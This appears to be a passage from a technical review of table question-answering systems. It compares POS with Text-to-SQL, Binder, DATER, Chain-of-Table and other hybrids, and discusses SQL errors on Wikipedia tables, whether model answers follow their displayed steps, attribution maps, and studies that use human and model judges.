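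By the first estimate, the fallback adds 3.6 points of correct answers and 10.0 points of wrong ones on WikiTQ. If POS left those questions unanswered, 64.5% of its remaining answers would be right, compared with 59.3% now. Unanswered questions earn no credit on a benchmark, so the fallback raises the score. A user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might prefer to turn it off.

### What goes wrong on tables from the web

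The tables in TabFact and WikiTQ come from Wikipedia, whose editors write for human readers. Nguyen and colleagues say that operations often fail because of special symbols in the table. A golf table in their paper, from the 1998 Open Championship, has a good candidate in the name "mark o'meara". SQL marks the start and end of a piece of text with single quotation marks, so in this command the apostrophe ends the name too early:

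```sql
SELECT *
FROM table_sql
WHERE player = 'mark o'meara';
```

In `'mark o'meara'`, SQLite reads the text as "mark o", can't parse what follows, and reports an error. The apostrophe in the name must be doubled, as in `'mark o''meara'`. If the model doesn't double it, POS falls back on a direct answer.

A failure of this kind gets noticed, but numbers stored as text can cause wrong answers without raising an error. In the same golf table, one score is "68 + 71 + 76 = 215", with three rounds and their total in one cell. Five of the golfers shown have totals below 214, but `WHERE score < 214` returns none of them because SQLite compares the values as text, character by character. Every score begins with a 6 or a 7, and both sort after the 2 in "214".

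Sorting has the same problem. The `place` column contains values such as "1", "5", "t2" and "t10", where "t" marks a tie. In text order these run 1, 5, t10, t2, which puts the fifth-place golfer ahead of those tied for second. The football table could also be sorted wrongly if one missing score, written as a dash, led the software to treat the whole `opponents` column as text. In descending order "7" would then come before "14", and the plan would wrongly pick Xavier instead of Ole Miss as the team that scored most against Kentucky. This is presumably part of the reason the translation prompt lists column types, since a model told that a column holds text can convert it to numbers first with `CAST(opponents AS INTEGER)`.

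Software that tries to fix column types can corrupt the data. In the previous section's table of African football clubs, the columns for the first and second legs of each tie contain dates instead of scores. Maseru United, which lost 3 - 5 on aggregate, has the entries 9999-01-02 and 9999-02-03. These look like scores of 1 - 2 and 2 - 3, which add up to 3 - 5, so an earlier conversion probably turned the scores into dates. Any plan that looks up the score of a single match in those columns will fail, however well it is written.

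Spelling mismatches can also lead to wrong answers. One TabFact statement is that Thomas Bjørn, of Denmark, has a score of 68 + 71 + 76 = 215. His name appears in the golf table as "thomas bjãrn", apparently because of a character-encoding error. The plan first selects the rows where the player is "thomas bjørn". No row matches, so the later filters receive no rows and POS returns FALSE, although the benchmark's label is TRUE.

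Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations of this failure. The planner may have made a mistake, since it could see the table and should have used the spelling there. Or the names may refer to two different people, in which case POS was right and the label is wrong. The first explanation is much more convincing, because the row has the right country and exactly the right score, and a person would recognise the golfer at once. Nguyen and colleagues also mention the lack of accent normalisation (replacing accented letters with plain ones). Normalisation wouldn't have helped here, because the name in the statement would become "bjorn" and the name in the table "bjarn", which still don't match.

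SQL's `LIKE` operator allows a looser comparison. A percent sign in the pattern stands for any characters, so `player LIKE 'thomas bj%rn'` matches both spellings. The plan about Manjeet uses `LIKE` because the table cell reads "manjeet kaur (ind)". But a loose pattern can match too much. In a longer football table, a search for `'%georgia%'` would find "georgia tech" as well as "9 georgia", and the count would be too high.

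POS treats an empty intermediate table as an ordinary result, since a filter that matches nothing is valid SQL and some statements are false because no row fits. But in cases like Bjørn's, a checker who sees the table become empty after the first filter has good reason to look at the spelling.

Even clean cells can be hard to query with SQL. Khoja, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Weaver* that SQL struggles with free text or images in tables when a question depends on what they mean. For instance, match reports might say in many different ways that a team played badly, and no simple condition would select those rows. Their system combines SQL steps and language-model steps in one plan. This handles more questions, but because the database no longer runs every step, there is no guarantee that each one ran exactly as written.

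### Cleaning the table first

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that better preprocessing could prevent failed commands, and point to NormTab, a method by Nahid and Rafiei that converts tables to a consistent format before any query runs. A cleaned golf table might have a numeric column for each round and one for the total, and a `place` column with 10 instead of "t10".

By the estimates above, if cleaning made every command run on WikiTQ, and SQL then did as well on the questions where commands had failed as it does on the others, accuracy would rise from 59.3% to about 64.5%. On TabFact, where few commands fail, the gain would be about 0.3 points. These figures leave out the silent failures, such as the text comparison that finds no golfer below 214. Cleaning could prevent some of those too, but Nguyen and colleagues count them among the planning errors, so we can't tell how many there are.

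Cleaning also adds a stage that the explanation has to cover. A conversion can destroy the information a question asks for, as it did when the football scores became dates, and a checker who sees only the converted table might not realise that anything is missing. If a language model does the cleaning, it could change a value without any later command showing the change, so the checker would need to see the original table next to the cleaned one.

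## Whether the program or the language model gives the final answer

A language model can also introduce hidden changes at the end, when it reads the last table and writes the answer itself. In POS, the output of the last SQL command is the answer, unless a command has failed. Several competing systems also show their intermediate tables and give explanations that look much like those of POS, but in most of them a model writes the answer, so a person can check less of the process.

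### Answers that come out of a program

In Text-to-SQL, the model is used only once, to write the query. Anyone can run the query again and get the same result, so the only uncertain part is whether the query fits the question. This is difficult to judge for a hard question, because a single command may filter, group and compare.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages*, introduced Binder, which allows the SQL to call a language model while it runs. In their example, a user wants the best-selling shirt that comes from North America and contains no chemicals. The table lists countries but not continents, so no ordinary condition can select the right rows. In outline, Binder's query is:

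```sql
SELECT shirt
FROM table_sql
WHERE f("North America?"; made_in) = 'yes'
  AND f("No chemicals?"; shirt) = 'yes'
ORDER BY sales DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

Each `f` sends a column to the model with a short question, and the model returns a yes or no for every row. SQL then filters on these answers as it would on any other column. A second type of call returns a single value. For example, when the question is which shirt is most suitable for a formal event, Binder sends the shirt column to the model, and the model picks one.

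A call can contain any part of the question. Cheng and colleagues point out that if it contains the whole question and the whole table, the program is equivalent to a model answering directly. Binder's final answer therefore always comes out of a program, and Nguyen and colleagues classify it that way in their comparison of systems, but this says little about how much of the work SQL did. (An appendix to their paper says instead that Binder gives a simplified table to a model for the final answer, which doesn't match the original description.)

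Rerunning the code can't verify what a model call returns, but a reader can inspect the returned column and easily see whether an entry such as "Canada: yes" is right. These calls can go wrong. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 of Binder's errors on WikiTQ and found 15 in which the program was correct but its execution gave the wrong answer. In another 32, the program should have called the model but didn't.

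A program that gives a wrong answer can still be useful, because a reader may be able to find the error and fix it. In one of the failures, the question asks when Kansas State first won a game by double digits, and the table puts each winning team's name and score in the same cell. Binder's program called the model to extract the points, but it also required the whole cell to equal "kansas state", which no cell did, so the result was empty. A reader can find that condition and replace it with a looser match. The program's test for a margin of `> 10` would also miss a win by exactly ten. When the model answered directly, it gave 1967 instead of 1926, and a reader had nothing to correct.

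Binder also generates 20 programs for each question and takes a majority vote on their answers. A single program shown to the user is therefore only part of the explanation, because the final answer also depends on the other programs.

### A model that answers from a smaller table

Ye, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Versatile Decomposers*, described DATER, which uses SQL to establish facts but not to give the answer. It works in three stages:

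1. A model reads the table and lists the numbers of the rows and columns that seem relevant. These make up a sub-table.
2. A model breaks the question into short statements with blanks for the numbers and translates each into SQL. The database runs the queries, and the results fill the blanks.
3. A model reads the sub-table and the completed statements, then answers.

One WikiTQ question asks for the combined number of listings from Barrington, Farmington and Rochester. DATER writes a statement for each town, and SQL counts 1, 1 and 3 listings. The model adds these up and answers 5. Without the SQL, the same model used a count of one listing per town and answered 3. A reader can check the counts in DATER's answer, but the addition happens inside the model. This sum is easy to redo, but with a longer calculation the reader would see only the inputs and the result, not the steps between them.

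*Chain-of-Table* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the format of POS. A model repeatedly chooses one of five operations: add a column, select rows, select columns, group rows and count them, or sort. A second call supplies the details, such as which column to sort by, and ordinary code then changes the table. When the model decides no more operations are needed, a last call gives it the final table and the question, and it writes the answer. For instance, to find the actor who appears most often in a table, the system can keep the actor column, group by actor and sort by the counts, so that the model only has to read the top row.

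The five operations differ in how easily a person can check them. Sorting and grouping follow fixed rules, so the column name determines the result. But the model selects rows by listing their numbers instead of giving a condition, and it also supplies the values when the system adds a column.

Nguyen and colleagues ran both systems on the statement "the wildcats kept the opposing team scoreless in four games". Both selected the same five games:

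| Game | Opponent | Opponent's points | Kentucky's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cincinnati | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | Xavier | 7 | 20 |
| 4 | Georgia | 0 | 26 |
| 5 | Vanderbilt | 0 | 14 |
| 9 | Evansville | 0 | 36 |

Game 3 doesn't belong there, since Xavier scored 7 points. Both systems still gave the correct answer, TRUE. The explanation from Chain-of-Table is hard to follow even before that point. It lists the selected rows as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 because the system counts from zero, so a reader counting from one would think it had kept the Ole Miss game.

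The model may have counted the zeros in the five rows. In DATER it may instead have relied on the completed statement, which already gave the number of such games as four. Neither explanation shows which it did. POS would have given a different verdict, FALSE, because its last command counts rows and this table has five.

A language model that gives the final answer can therefore compensate for mistakes in the earlier steps. This helps accuracy but weakens the steps as evidence, because the answer can be correct even when the table it came from is wrong.

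Rows selected by a SQL condition are also easier to check than rows the model lists by number. Anyone can compare `WHERE opponents = 0` with the statement, and the database applies the condition to every row. To check a list of row numbers, a person has to go through the original table and judge each row, which takes a minute for ten games but repeats most of the system's work for several hundred rows. This is the only way to find a relevant row that the model left out.

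### SQL results as evidence for a model

To avoid leaving out relevant data, *H-STAR* (Abhyankar, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) makes every selection twice. It first chooses columns with SQL, then has a language model choose columns from the table with its rows and columns swapped. It keeps any column that either method picked, and selects rows in a similar way.

In one example, the question is how long the New York Americans, a soccer team, took to win the National Cup after 1936. SQL selected the year column but missed the cup column, which the language model added. SQL then found the 1953/54 season, and the model added 1936/37. The team won the cup in both seasons, and the answer depends on the difference between them.

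If the model classifies a question as needing calculation, it writes another SQL query for the smaller table. A final model call then receives the result as extra evidence, along with the table and the question. This helps when the SQL query finds the right data but returns the wrong kind of answer. In one example from the paper, a query returned a value when the question called for a yes or no.

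However, the model doesn't have to use the SQL result, and the user can't tell how much the result affected the answer. The selection method also lets irrelevant rows through, because one method can't remove what the other has chosen. But H-STAR reduces the average WikiTQ table from 159 cells to 18, few enough for a person to read them all and work out the answer independently. This check works only if the selection hasn't left out anything important.

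*Chain-of-Query*, which builds SQL clause by clause, divides the work similarly. SQL does the mechanical operations, and a language model makes the inferences that lead to the answer.

Weaver, the system from Khoja and colleagues that mixes SQL and model steps, needs a model for a different reason. One of their questions is which country had the most competitors in the 1990 British Grand Prix, and the table names the drivers but not their countries. SQL first lists the drivers, and a model adds each driver's country from what it learned in training. SQL can then count the drivers from each country, and a model gives the answer. Readers can see the new column, but the table contains no evidence for it, so to check it they have to know or look up where drivers such as Alex Caffi came from.

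Before the plan runs, a second model looks for gaps in it and revises it. Weaver is unusual among these systems in comparing the plan with the question, although the second model can miss the same gap as the first. If a step fails, Weaver continues from the last table that worked. This could mislead someone checking the steps, because a step that appears in the plan may have had no effect on the answer.

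In every one of these systems a model has to interpret the question. The table lists the places after that where running the code again can't settle whether the system was right:

| System | What gives the final answer | Later work that depends on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | SQL | None |
| POS | SQL | None, except in the fallback |
| Binder | SQL with model calls | Each call |
| DATER | Model | Choice of rows and columns, final answer |
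| Chain-of-Table | Model | Choice of rows, added values, final answer |
| H-STAR | Model | Some of the rows and columns, final answer |
| Weaver | Model | Added values, final answer |
| Chain-of-Query | Model | Final answer |

Some questions can't be answered without a language model. Cheng and colleagues cite an estimate that plain SQL can't answer about 20% of WikiTQ questions. Khoja and colleagues identified 510 of the 4,344 test questions, or 12%, as needing both SQL and a model. They checked those by hand, but they started from questions on which Binder had called a model, so they probably missed others. For the remaining questions, designers choose whether to let a model give the answer.

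### Whether a model follows the steps it has written

A language model's final answer could still depend on the displayed steps. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changed too. It used 12 openly available models with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

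They also chose four benchmarks on which a model first writes a structured intermediate result, and a fixed rule then determines the answer from it:

| Benchmark | Task | Intermediate result | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a chemistry answer | Checklist | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Judge a factual claim | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | 178 |
| TabFact | Judge a statement about a table | Query | 1,252 |
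| CRUXEval | Predict a program's output | Record of the variables at each line | 788 |

The paper at one point calls the TabFact queries SQL, but the prompt defines a special query language with its own functions. In that language, the football statement could become:

```text
eq{count{filter_eq{all_rows; opponents; 0}}; 4}=True
```

This query selects the rows where `opponents` is 0, counts them and tests whether the count equals 4, which gives a verdict of true. Suppose someone replaces `opponents` with `wildcats_points`. Kentucky was scoreless in only one game, against Alabama, so the edited query gives a count of 1 and a verdict of false. A model should now answer false if it follows the query, but will still answer true if it ignores the query and reads the table.

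Somov and colleagues made this type of edit to correct queries. When the model's query was wrong, they replaced it with a correct one. In both cases they put the new query into the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and had the model add only the verdict.

They defined two main measures. The first is self-consistency, the share of items on which the model's original answer matches its own intermediate result:

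$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[C(\hat m_i)=\hat y_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $\hat m_i$ is the query the model wrote for item $i$, and $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer. $C$ is the fixed rule, so $C(\hat m_i)$ is the verdict the query gives. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't.

Self-consistency alone can't show that the model used the query, because the model might have reached the same verdict by reading the table. The second measure, strong faithfulness, also requires the new answer $\hat y_i^{\star}$ to match the edited query $m_i^{\star}$:

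$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[C(\hat m_i)=\hat y_i \;\text{and}\; C(m_i^{\star})=\hat y_i^{\star}\right]$$

On TabFact, strong faithfulness averaged about 0.22. The best model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.56:

| Model | Original answer matches its query | New answer matches the edited query | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
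| Qwen-3 32B | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The average of 0.22 is weak evidence that models mostly ignore their queries, because much of it probably reflects queries that didn't work at all. TabFact has only two verdicts, so even a random guess would match a working query about half the time. One model's score of 0.04 is too low to come from guessing, which suggests that most of its queries gave no verdict that an answer could match.

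For 11 of the 12 models, self-consistency is also within 0.05 of the rate at which the model's queries gave the right verdict when an external tool ran them. Looking only at items on which the first answer matched is a fairer test of whether models follow their queries. On those items, the second answer also matched the edited query about three quarters of the time on average, and 85% of the time for Qwen3-235B, the best model.

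On the other three benchmarks, strong faithfulness was on average 18 to 23 points below self-consistency. The most striking case was Qwen3-235B on CRUXEval, which scored 0.74 on self-consistency and 0.16 on strong faithfulness. Somov and colleagues argue that capable models can work out the output from the program's code and so don't need the recorded variables. Better models may therefore depend less on the steps they show, at least when they can solve the problem without them.

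Models also followed edits that made a correct structure wrong more often than edits that corrected a wrong one, so correcting a step may not fix the answer. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the corrections were on items the model had already got wrong, which were probably harder.

Writing a query first seemed to improve accuracy on TabFact. Across the same 11 models, accuracy averaged 0.41 without a query and about 0.47 with one. Including Qwen3-235B raises the second average to 0.49, but the first average leaves that model out. The effect varied widely between models. Qwen-3 32B rose from 0.28 to 0.73, while Falcon-3 7B fell from 0.86 to 0.56. A score of 0.28 on true-or-false questions is well below what guessing would give, which suggests problems with the answer format. The small average gain is weak evidence that the query improved the models' reasoning.

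### Attempts to make the answer follow the steps

Somov and colleagues then had the models pass their intermediate result to a tool that computed the answer. In most of the model and benchmark combinations they tested, the gap between self-consistency and strong faithfulness fell below 0.03. They conclude that much of the original gap arose because models have trouble carrying out the rule themselves. The tool also makes the test easier, since a model only has to copy the edited query into the tool call. POS doesn't rely on the model even for this copying, because its software sends each command straight to SQLite.

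Stronger instructions did little to improve faithfulness. One prompt told the models that someone might have altered the intermediate result and that they should trust it over the original material. A more forceful version told them to treat the intermediate result as the ultimate truth. On TabFact, strong faithfulness for Qwen-3 8B stayed at 0.18 or 0.19 with either prompt, and for Llama-3.1 8B it fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

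Training was more successful, but not consistently. It used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other. The preferred response followed the edit, and the rejected one kept the original answer. Strong faithfulness for Qwen-3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem but only from 0.19 to 0.26 on TabFact, where its accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.79. Llama-3.1 8B gained 30 points in accuracy on TabFact but only one in strong faithfulness. A system can therefore become much more accurate without its answers depending much more on the steps it displays.

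These experiments require tasks with a known correct intermediate result, which many real tasks don't have. They cover only open models, mostly of moderate size, and larger models may behave differently. The special query language also puts the models at a disadvantage, because they were trained on far more SQL.

Somov and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen models, in which a model writes out extended working before it answers. With that mode on, a model might carry out the query more carefully, or it might use the extra working to solve the problem from the table and ignore the query, but the experiment can't show which.

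The results apply only partly to the hybrid systems above. In the experiment, the model could still see the original table and answer from it. The final call in Chain-of-Table receives only the last table, so a row that an earlier step removed can't affect the answer unless the model remembers it from training. The model can bypass the evidence more easily in DATER and H-STAR, which give it an SQL result alongside a table. If the two disagree, the model can follow either one.

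### Faithful execution of a bad plan

The tool made answers on TabFact follow the queries much more closely, but it also reduced average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.28. The models had often given the right verdict after writing a query that was wrong or unusable. Once the tool's output became the answer, those queries produced wrong answers or none. The strongest models lost less accuracy, with Qwen3-235B falling from 0.73 to 0.66. Making the answer follow from the steps doesn't make the steps fit the question. This is also true of POS, most of whose wrong answers come from plans that ran without an error. The TabFact figures don't measure how much accuracy POS loses by leaving the answer to SQL, however, because POS uses a familiar language and smaller steps, and falls back on a model when a command fails.

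Using only SQL can even make the plan fit the question less well. Cheng and colleagues sampled 100 WikiTQ questions that plain SQL can't properly express but that both a plain SQL system and Binder had answered correctly, and checked how each system had reached its answer. The plain SQL program was right only by accident in 33% of cases, compared with 12% for Binder. Because Binder could call a language model within its program, it could write one that matched the question. However, each model call adds a step that a database can't verify.

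### POS with a model at the end

Nguyen and colleagues had to accept a similar trade-off for FeTaQA, the benchmark whose answers are whole sentences. The version of POS they used for it has a language model turn the last table into a sentence, which makes it a hybrid like Chain-of-Table by their own classification.

They compared it with GPT-4o-mini answering directly, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores mean more overlap with the wording of the reference answers:

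| Method | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 18.99 | 51.92 | 46.44 |
| Model with worked examples | 19.18 | 53.32 | 46.86 |
| POS with a model for the last step | 20.16 | 54.70 | 48.69 |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gain to the SQL steps, which give the model a smaller and more relevant table. That is plausible, but the gain over the model with worked examples is only about one point in BLEU and less than two in ROUGE-L. The comparison also doesn't show whether POS selects the data better than other hybrids, because it leaves them out.

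Nguyen and colleagues haven't tested how useful the explanations for these answers are. The loss of faithfulness need not be serious if the sentence only restates a small table. Suppose the last table for the submarine U-60 lists three ships sunk and one damaged, with their tonnage. A reader can compare each number in the reply with those four rows, and would notice if the model wrote that U-60 had sunk four ships. A total is harder to check if the model adds up the tonnage while writing the sentence, because the reader has to repeat the sum. If SQL does the addition, the total appears in the table. Nguyen and colleagues suggest linking parts of the reply to the table cells that support them, which would make checking quicker, but they haven't built this into POS.

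## Highlighting the cells each step used, and how well judges understood the result

POS can link the results of its SQL steps to table cells. The user sees a series of tables, one for each step, with the step written in plain English above the table and the cells it used coloured. Nguyen and colleagues call each coloured table an attribution map. They tested whether these explanations help people and language models predict POS's answers, and whether they help language models tell when those answers are wrong.

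### From a command to a coloured table

Step 2 of the football plan selects the rows where `opponents` is 0. To draw its map, POS does the following:

1. It adds a column, `idx`, that numbers the rows.
2. It runs the SQL command on the table with this extra column.
3. It reads the numbers left in `idx` to find which rows survived, here games 2, 4, 5 and 9.
4. It searches the text of the command for column names and finds `opponents` after `WHERE`.
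5. It colours the selected rows and columns yellow and the cells that meet the condition, the four zeros, green. Then it removes `idx`.

The colours go on the table as it was before the command ran, so the reader sees all ten games with four marked and can check which ones the filter removed. A table of only the games it kept would not show that a fifth scoreless game was missing.

The search for column names uses text patterns and covers the `SELECT`, `WHERE` and `ORDER BY` parts of a command. Nguyen and colleagues do not list `GROUP BY`, so a column used only for grouping might stay uncoloured.

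Maps are most informative for filters. A sort keeps every row, so its map marks every row. A command that counts rows replaces them with a new number and drops their index numbers. For the last step of the football plan, the reader has to count the rows in the table and compare the result with the English.

Highlighting also can't show a condition the plan leaves out. When the plan omitted the added condition "while scoring more than 20 points", all the green cells would have been in the `opponents` column, drawing attention away from `wildcats_points`, where the mistake would be visible.

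### Hiding the SQL behind the English

The SQL is hidden because it overwhelmed people in the user studies. This is risky because a command might not do what the English above it describes.

The maps reduce this danger because POS builds them from the SQL rather than the English. If the model had translated "Select rows where 'opponents' is 0" as `WHERE opponents >= 0`, the map would colour all ten rows and the reader would see that something was wrong. Smaller errors are harder to see. If a step should select games in which Kentucky scored more than 20 points but the SQL uses `>= 20`, the map would wrongly mark the Cincinnati and Xavier games, in which Kentucky scored exactly 20. A careful reader could catch this among ten games but would probably miss it among several hundred. When a step computes an average, the map may not show an error at all, so the reader has to redo the calculation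 or read the SQL.

Leaving the SQL out by default is therefore reasonable, but there is little reason to withhold it completely. A button that reveals the command would let an expert check a step they doubt without showing the SQL to everyone else.

### Finding the cells after the answer

When a language model writes the answer, there is no final command that shows which cells were used. *TRACEBACK* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for those cells afterwards. Given a table, a question and a finished answer, it uses a series of language-model calls to choose the relevant columns, filter the rows, split the question into smaller ones, find the cells that answer each, and match those cells to phrases in the answer. If the answer is that an event lasted 50 seconds, the system should return the cells with the start and end times, even though neither time appears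 in the answer.

Anvekar and colleagues compared its choices with human annotations for about 1,500 questions. Precision is the percentage of the chosen cells that the annotators had also marked, and recall is the percentage of the annotators' cells that the system found:

| Source of the tables | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (Wikipedia) | 74.20 | 67.05 |
| FeTaQA (Wikipedia) | 89.81 | 78.84 |
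| AITQA (airlines' annual reports) | 52.37 | 95.22 |

On the airline tables, nearly half the cells it picked were unnecessary. POS can read from a filter's output which rows were kept, so it doesn't have to estimate them.

POS marks the cells that its commands used, whereas TraceBack marks cells that could support the answer, regardless of which cells the system used to produce it. If the answer is wrong, a system built to find support might supply convincing evidence for the mistake. The benchmark doesn't test this because it pairs questions with reference answers. TraceBack would be more useful for the version of POS that writes whole sentences for FeTaQA, where the reader needs to know which cell each phrase came from.

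### Which answers the judges saw

Nguyen and colleagues compared explanations from POS, Text-to-SQL, DATER and Chain-of-Table. All except Text-to-SQL's used coloured tables, although Chain-of-Table's lacked the green cells. The Text-to-SQL explanation showed only the question, the table and the command. It could have had colours too, since a single command with `WHERE opponents = 0` selects the same four rows. Comparing POS with Text-to-SQL therefore can't separate the effect of splitting the question from the effect of highlighting.

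How to interpret the scores depends partly on how often the judged answers were right, and so on which model produced them. That model was most likely GPT-3.5, because the OpenAI judges' scores for POS were already in the earlier version of the paper, which used GPT-3.5 by default, and because the paper gives an accuracy for Text-to-SQL only with that model. With GPT-3.5, POS was right on 78.31% of TabFact statements and 54.80% of WikiTQ questions, each between four and five points below its accuracy with GPT-4o-mini.

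The percentages indicate how many items were judged. On TabFact, every score from an OpenAI judge for DATER or Chain-of-Table equals a whole number of items out of 2,024, so these judges were almost certainly given the full test set. The human scores fit 190 responses for Text-to-SQL, 200 for DATER, 210 for Chain-of-Table and 200 for POS, which total the 800 responses the team collected.

### Which explanation the judges preferred

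In the preference test, three OpenAI models ranked the four explanations of each answer from 1 (best) to 4. They considered whether an explanation was clear, whether it was coherent, and whether it helped them understand the system's reasoning. The test used 707 TabFact statements on which the four systems were either all right or all wrong, so that a judge couldn't favour an explanation just because its answer was correct. Language models often favour an option because of its place in a list, so Nguyen and colleagues rotated the order four times and averaged the ranks:

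| Judge | Text-to-SQL | DATER | Chain-of-Table | POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.33 | 3.36 | 1.98 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.95 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 3.35 | 2.04 | 1.01 |

GPT-4o put POS first almost every time. But the team wrote a description of each method for the judges, and the POS description mentions more features than the others, including the green cells. This may have encouraged the judges to count features. No people took part, so the test doesn't show which explanation a human reader would prefer.

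Nguyen and colleagues argue that preference is a good guide to usefulness, because explanations with better ranks also scored higher in the other two tests. The correlations were 0.79 for the prediction test and 0.70 for the error-spotting test. Each is based on only 12 points, one for each pairing of four methods with three judges, and judges who agree about a method don't supply independent evidence.

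One of the team's results also weakens the argument. They tested self-explanation, in which GPT-4o-mini answers first and then explains its answer, with GPT-4o-mini also acting as the judge. Self-explanation came last in every ranking but scored 68.03% in the error-spotting test, lower than POS but higher than the other three methods. For this judge, the correlation between preference and error-spotting scores is 0.74 across the original four methods and falls to 0.25 when self-explanation is included.

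### Predicting what the system answered

In forward simulation, the judge sees the statement and the explanation but not the answer, and predicts whether the system said TRUE or FALSE. The aim is to match the system even when it is wrong. The human judges were 32 volunteers, all computer science students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Each session had ten items, and people could do more than one. The scores are percentages of correct predictions:

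| Judge | Text-to-SQL | DATER | Chain-of-Table | POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.68 | 86.50 | 84.29 | 93.00 |
| GPT-4 | 75.15 | 80.04 | 79.99 | 84.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.67 | 73.57 | 76.53 | 81.61 |
| GPT-4o | 73.73 | 78.21 | 79.55 | 85.25 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.08 | 86.63 | 79.10 | 90.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.31 | 91.38 | 84.18 | 90.59 |

POS came first with every judge except Qwen. Qwen and Llama are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Llama's scores for the other three methods correspond to 121 of 153, 149 of 172 and 140 of 177 items. These totals equal the numbers of items that people had judged, so the open-weight models were probably given that smaller sample. On roughly 170 items, DATER's lead over POS with Qwen as judge is little more than one item.

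The lead over DATER among people is larger but not secure. It comes from 186 correct responses out of 200 for POS and 173 out of 200 for DATER, a gap of 6.5 percentage points. If every response were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93\times 0.07}{200}+\frac{0.865\times 0.135}{200}}\approx 0.030$$

or 3.0 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.6 to 12.4 points, which only just excludes zero. The responses were not independent, though, because 32 people gave all 800, and some people are better at this than others. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 between the responses in a ten-item session would widen the interval to between -0.6 and 13.6. The leads over Chain-of-Table and Text-to-SQL, at 8.7 and 9.3 points, are safer.

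Participants also chose their method instead of being assigned one at random, so stronger students may have ended up in one group. They all studied computer science, which probably helped them read SQL, so the gap between POS and Text-to-SQL might be wider among ordinary office workers.

The format of POS makes this task easy. The last step of the football plan is to return TRUE if there are 4 rows, and a participant only has to count the four rows in the table beneath it. The printed explanation also has a final cell containing TRUE, which Nguyen and colleagues presumably removed for the test, since people would otherwise have scored close to 100%. In DATER and Chain-of-Table, the explanation stops where a language model takes over, so the participant has to guess the model's answer from the last table.

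If the steps in POS determine the answer, a reader should be able to work it out from them, so a faithful explanation ought to score highly on this test. But the test doesn't measure whether the reader notices a mistake. The Porto Novo plan never checked the match score, so a participant who predicted TRUE would earn full marks without noticing that the club lost.

A participant could also do well by ignoring the explanation and judging each statement correctly from the table, which would match the system's answer whenever the system was right. With GPT-3.5's answers, that would give about 65% for Text-to-SQL, 78% for DATER, 80% for Chain-of-Table and 78% for POS. Participants scored roughly 19, 8, 4 and 15 points higher, respectively. By this measure, the bare SQL command helped people at least as much as POS did, and it had the lowest raw score mainly because Text-to-SQL makes so many mistakes.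 These gains are rough because the items people saw may have been easier or harder than the full test set.

With POS explanations, the OpenAI models did worse than people, although the task only requires counting rows and applying a rule. Their prompt for this test appears to have contained only the explanation's text, in which case they never saw the colours.

### Whether models can stand in for people

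Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often a model and a person made the same prediction from the same explanation. Agreement was 90.59% with POS and between 70% and 83% with the other methods. The researchers suggest that language models could replace people in early tests of explanations, which would save much time.

Part of the difference follows from accuracy alone. With only two possible predictions, two judges who are usually right will usually agree. If a person is right 93% of the time, a model is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 80% of items. Under the same assumption, a person with 84% accuracy and a model with 80% agree on only 70%. The observed 90.59% agreement with POS is higher than accuracy alone would produce, so models and people seem to get some of the same items wrong. This supports using models for forward simulation with explanations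 like these, but it doesn't show that they can replace people in spotting wrong answers, because no person took that test.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Prediction verification is closer to what a user needs. The judge sees the statement, the explanation and the system's answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. The team may have planned a human version, since *Understanding Attribution Explanations*, a web page that appears to come from their study, has instructions for finding wrong predictions. The published results come only from language models. These are the percentages of correct decisions on TabFact, followed by the scores of an imaginary judge who accepts every answer:

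| Judge | Text-to-SQL | DATER | Chain-of-Table | POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49.93 | 57.56 | 60.38 | 72.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.37 | 55.43 | 61.36 | 76.74 |
| GPT-4o | 55.97 | 70.95 | 67.34 | 72.85 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 75.30 | 77.57 | 77.08 | 78.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.57 | 75.49 | 79.25 | 80.01 |
| Accepts all, GPT-3.5 answers | 64.71 | 78.01 | 80.20 | 78.31 |
| Accepts all, GPT-4o-mini answers | not reported | 80.98 | 84.24 | 82.70 |

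All five judges score highest with POS, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that its explanations are the most effective for verification. But a judge could match the system's own accuracy by accepting every answer without reading the explanations. On answers from GPT-3.5, the three OpenAI judges did worse than this baseline with POS, while Llama beat it by about four statements out of 2,024 and Qwen by 1.7 points. On answers from GPT-4o-mini, every judge did worse than the baseline.

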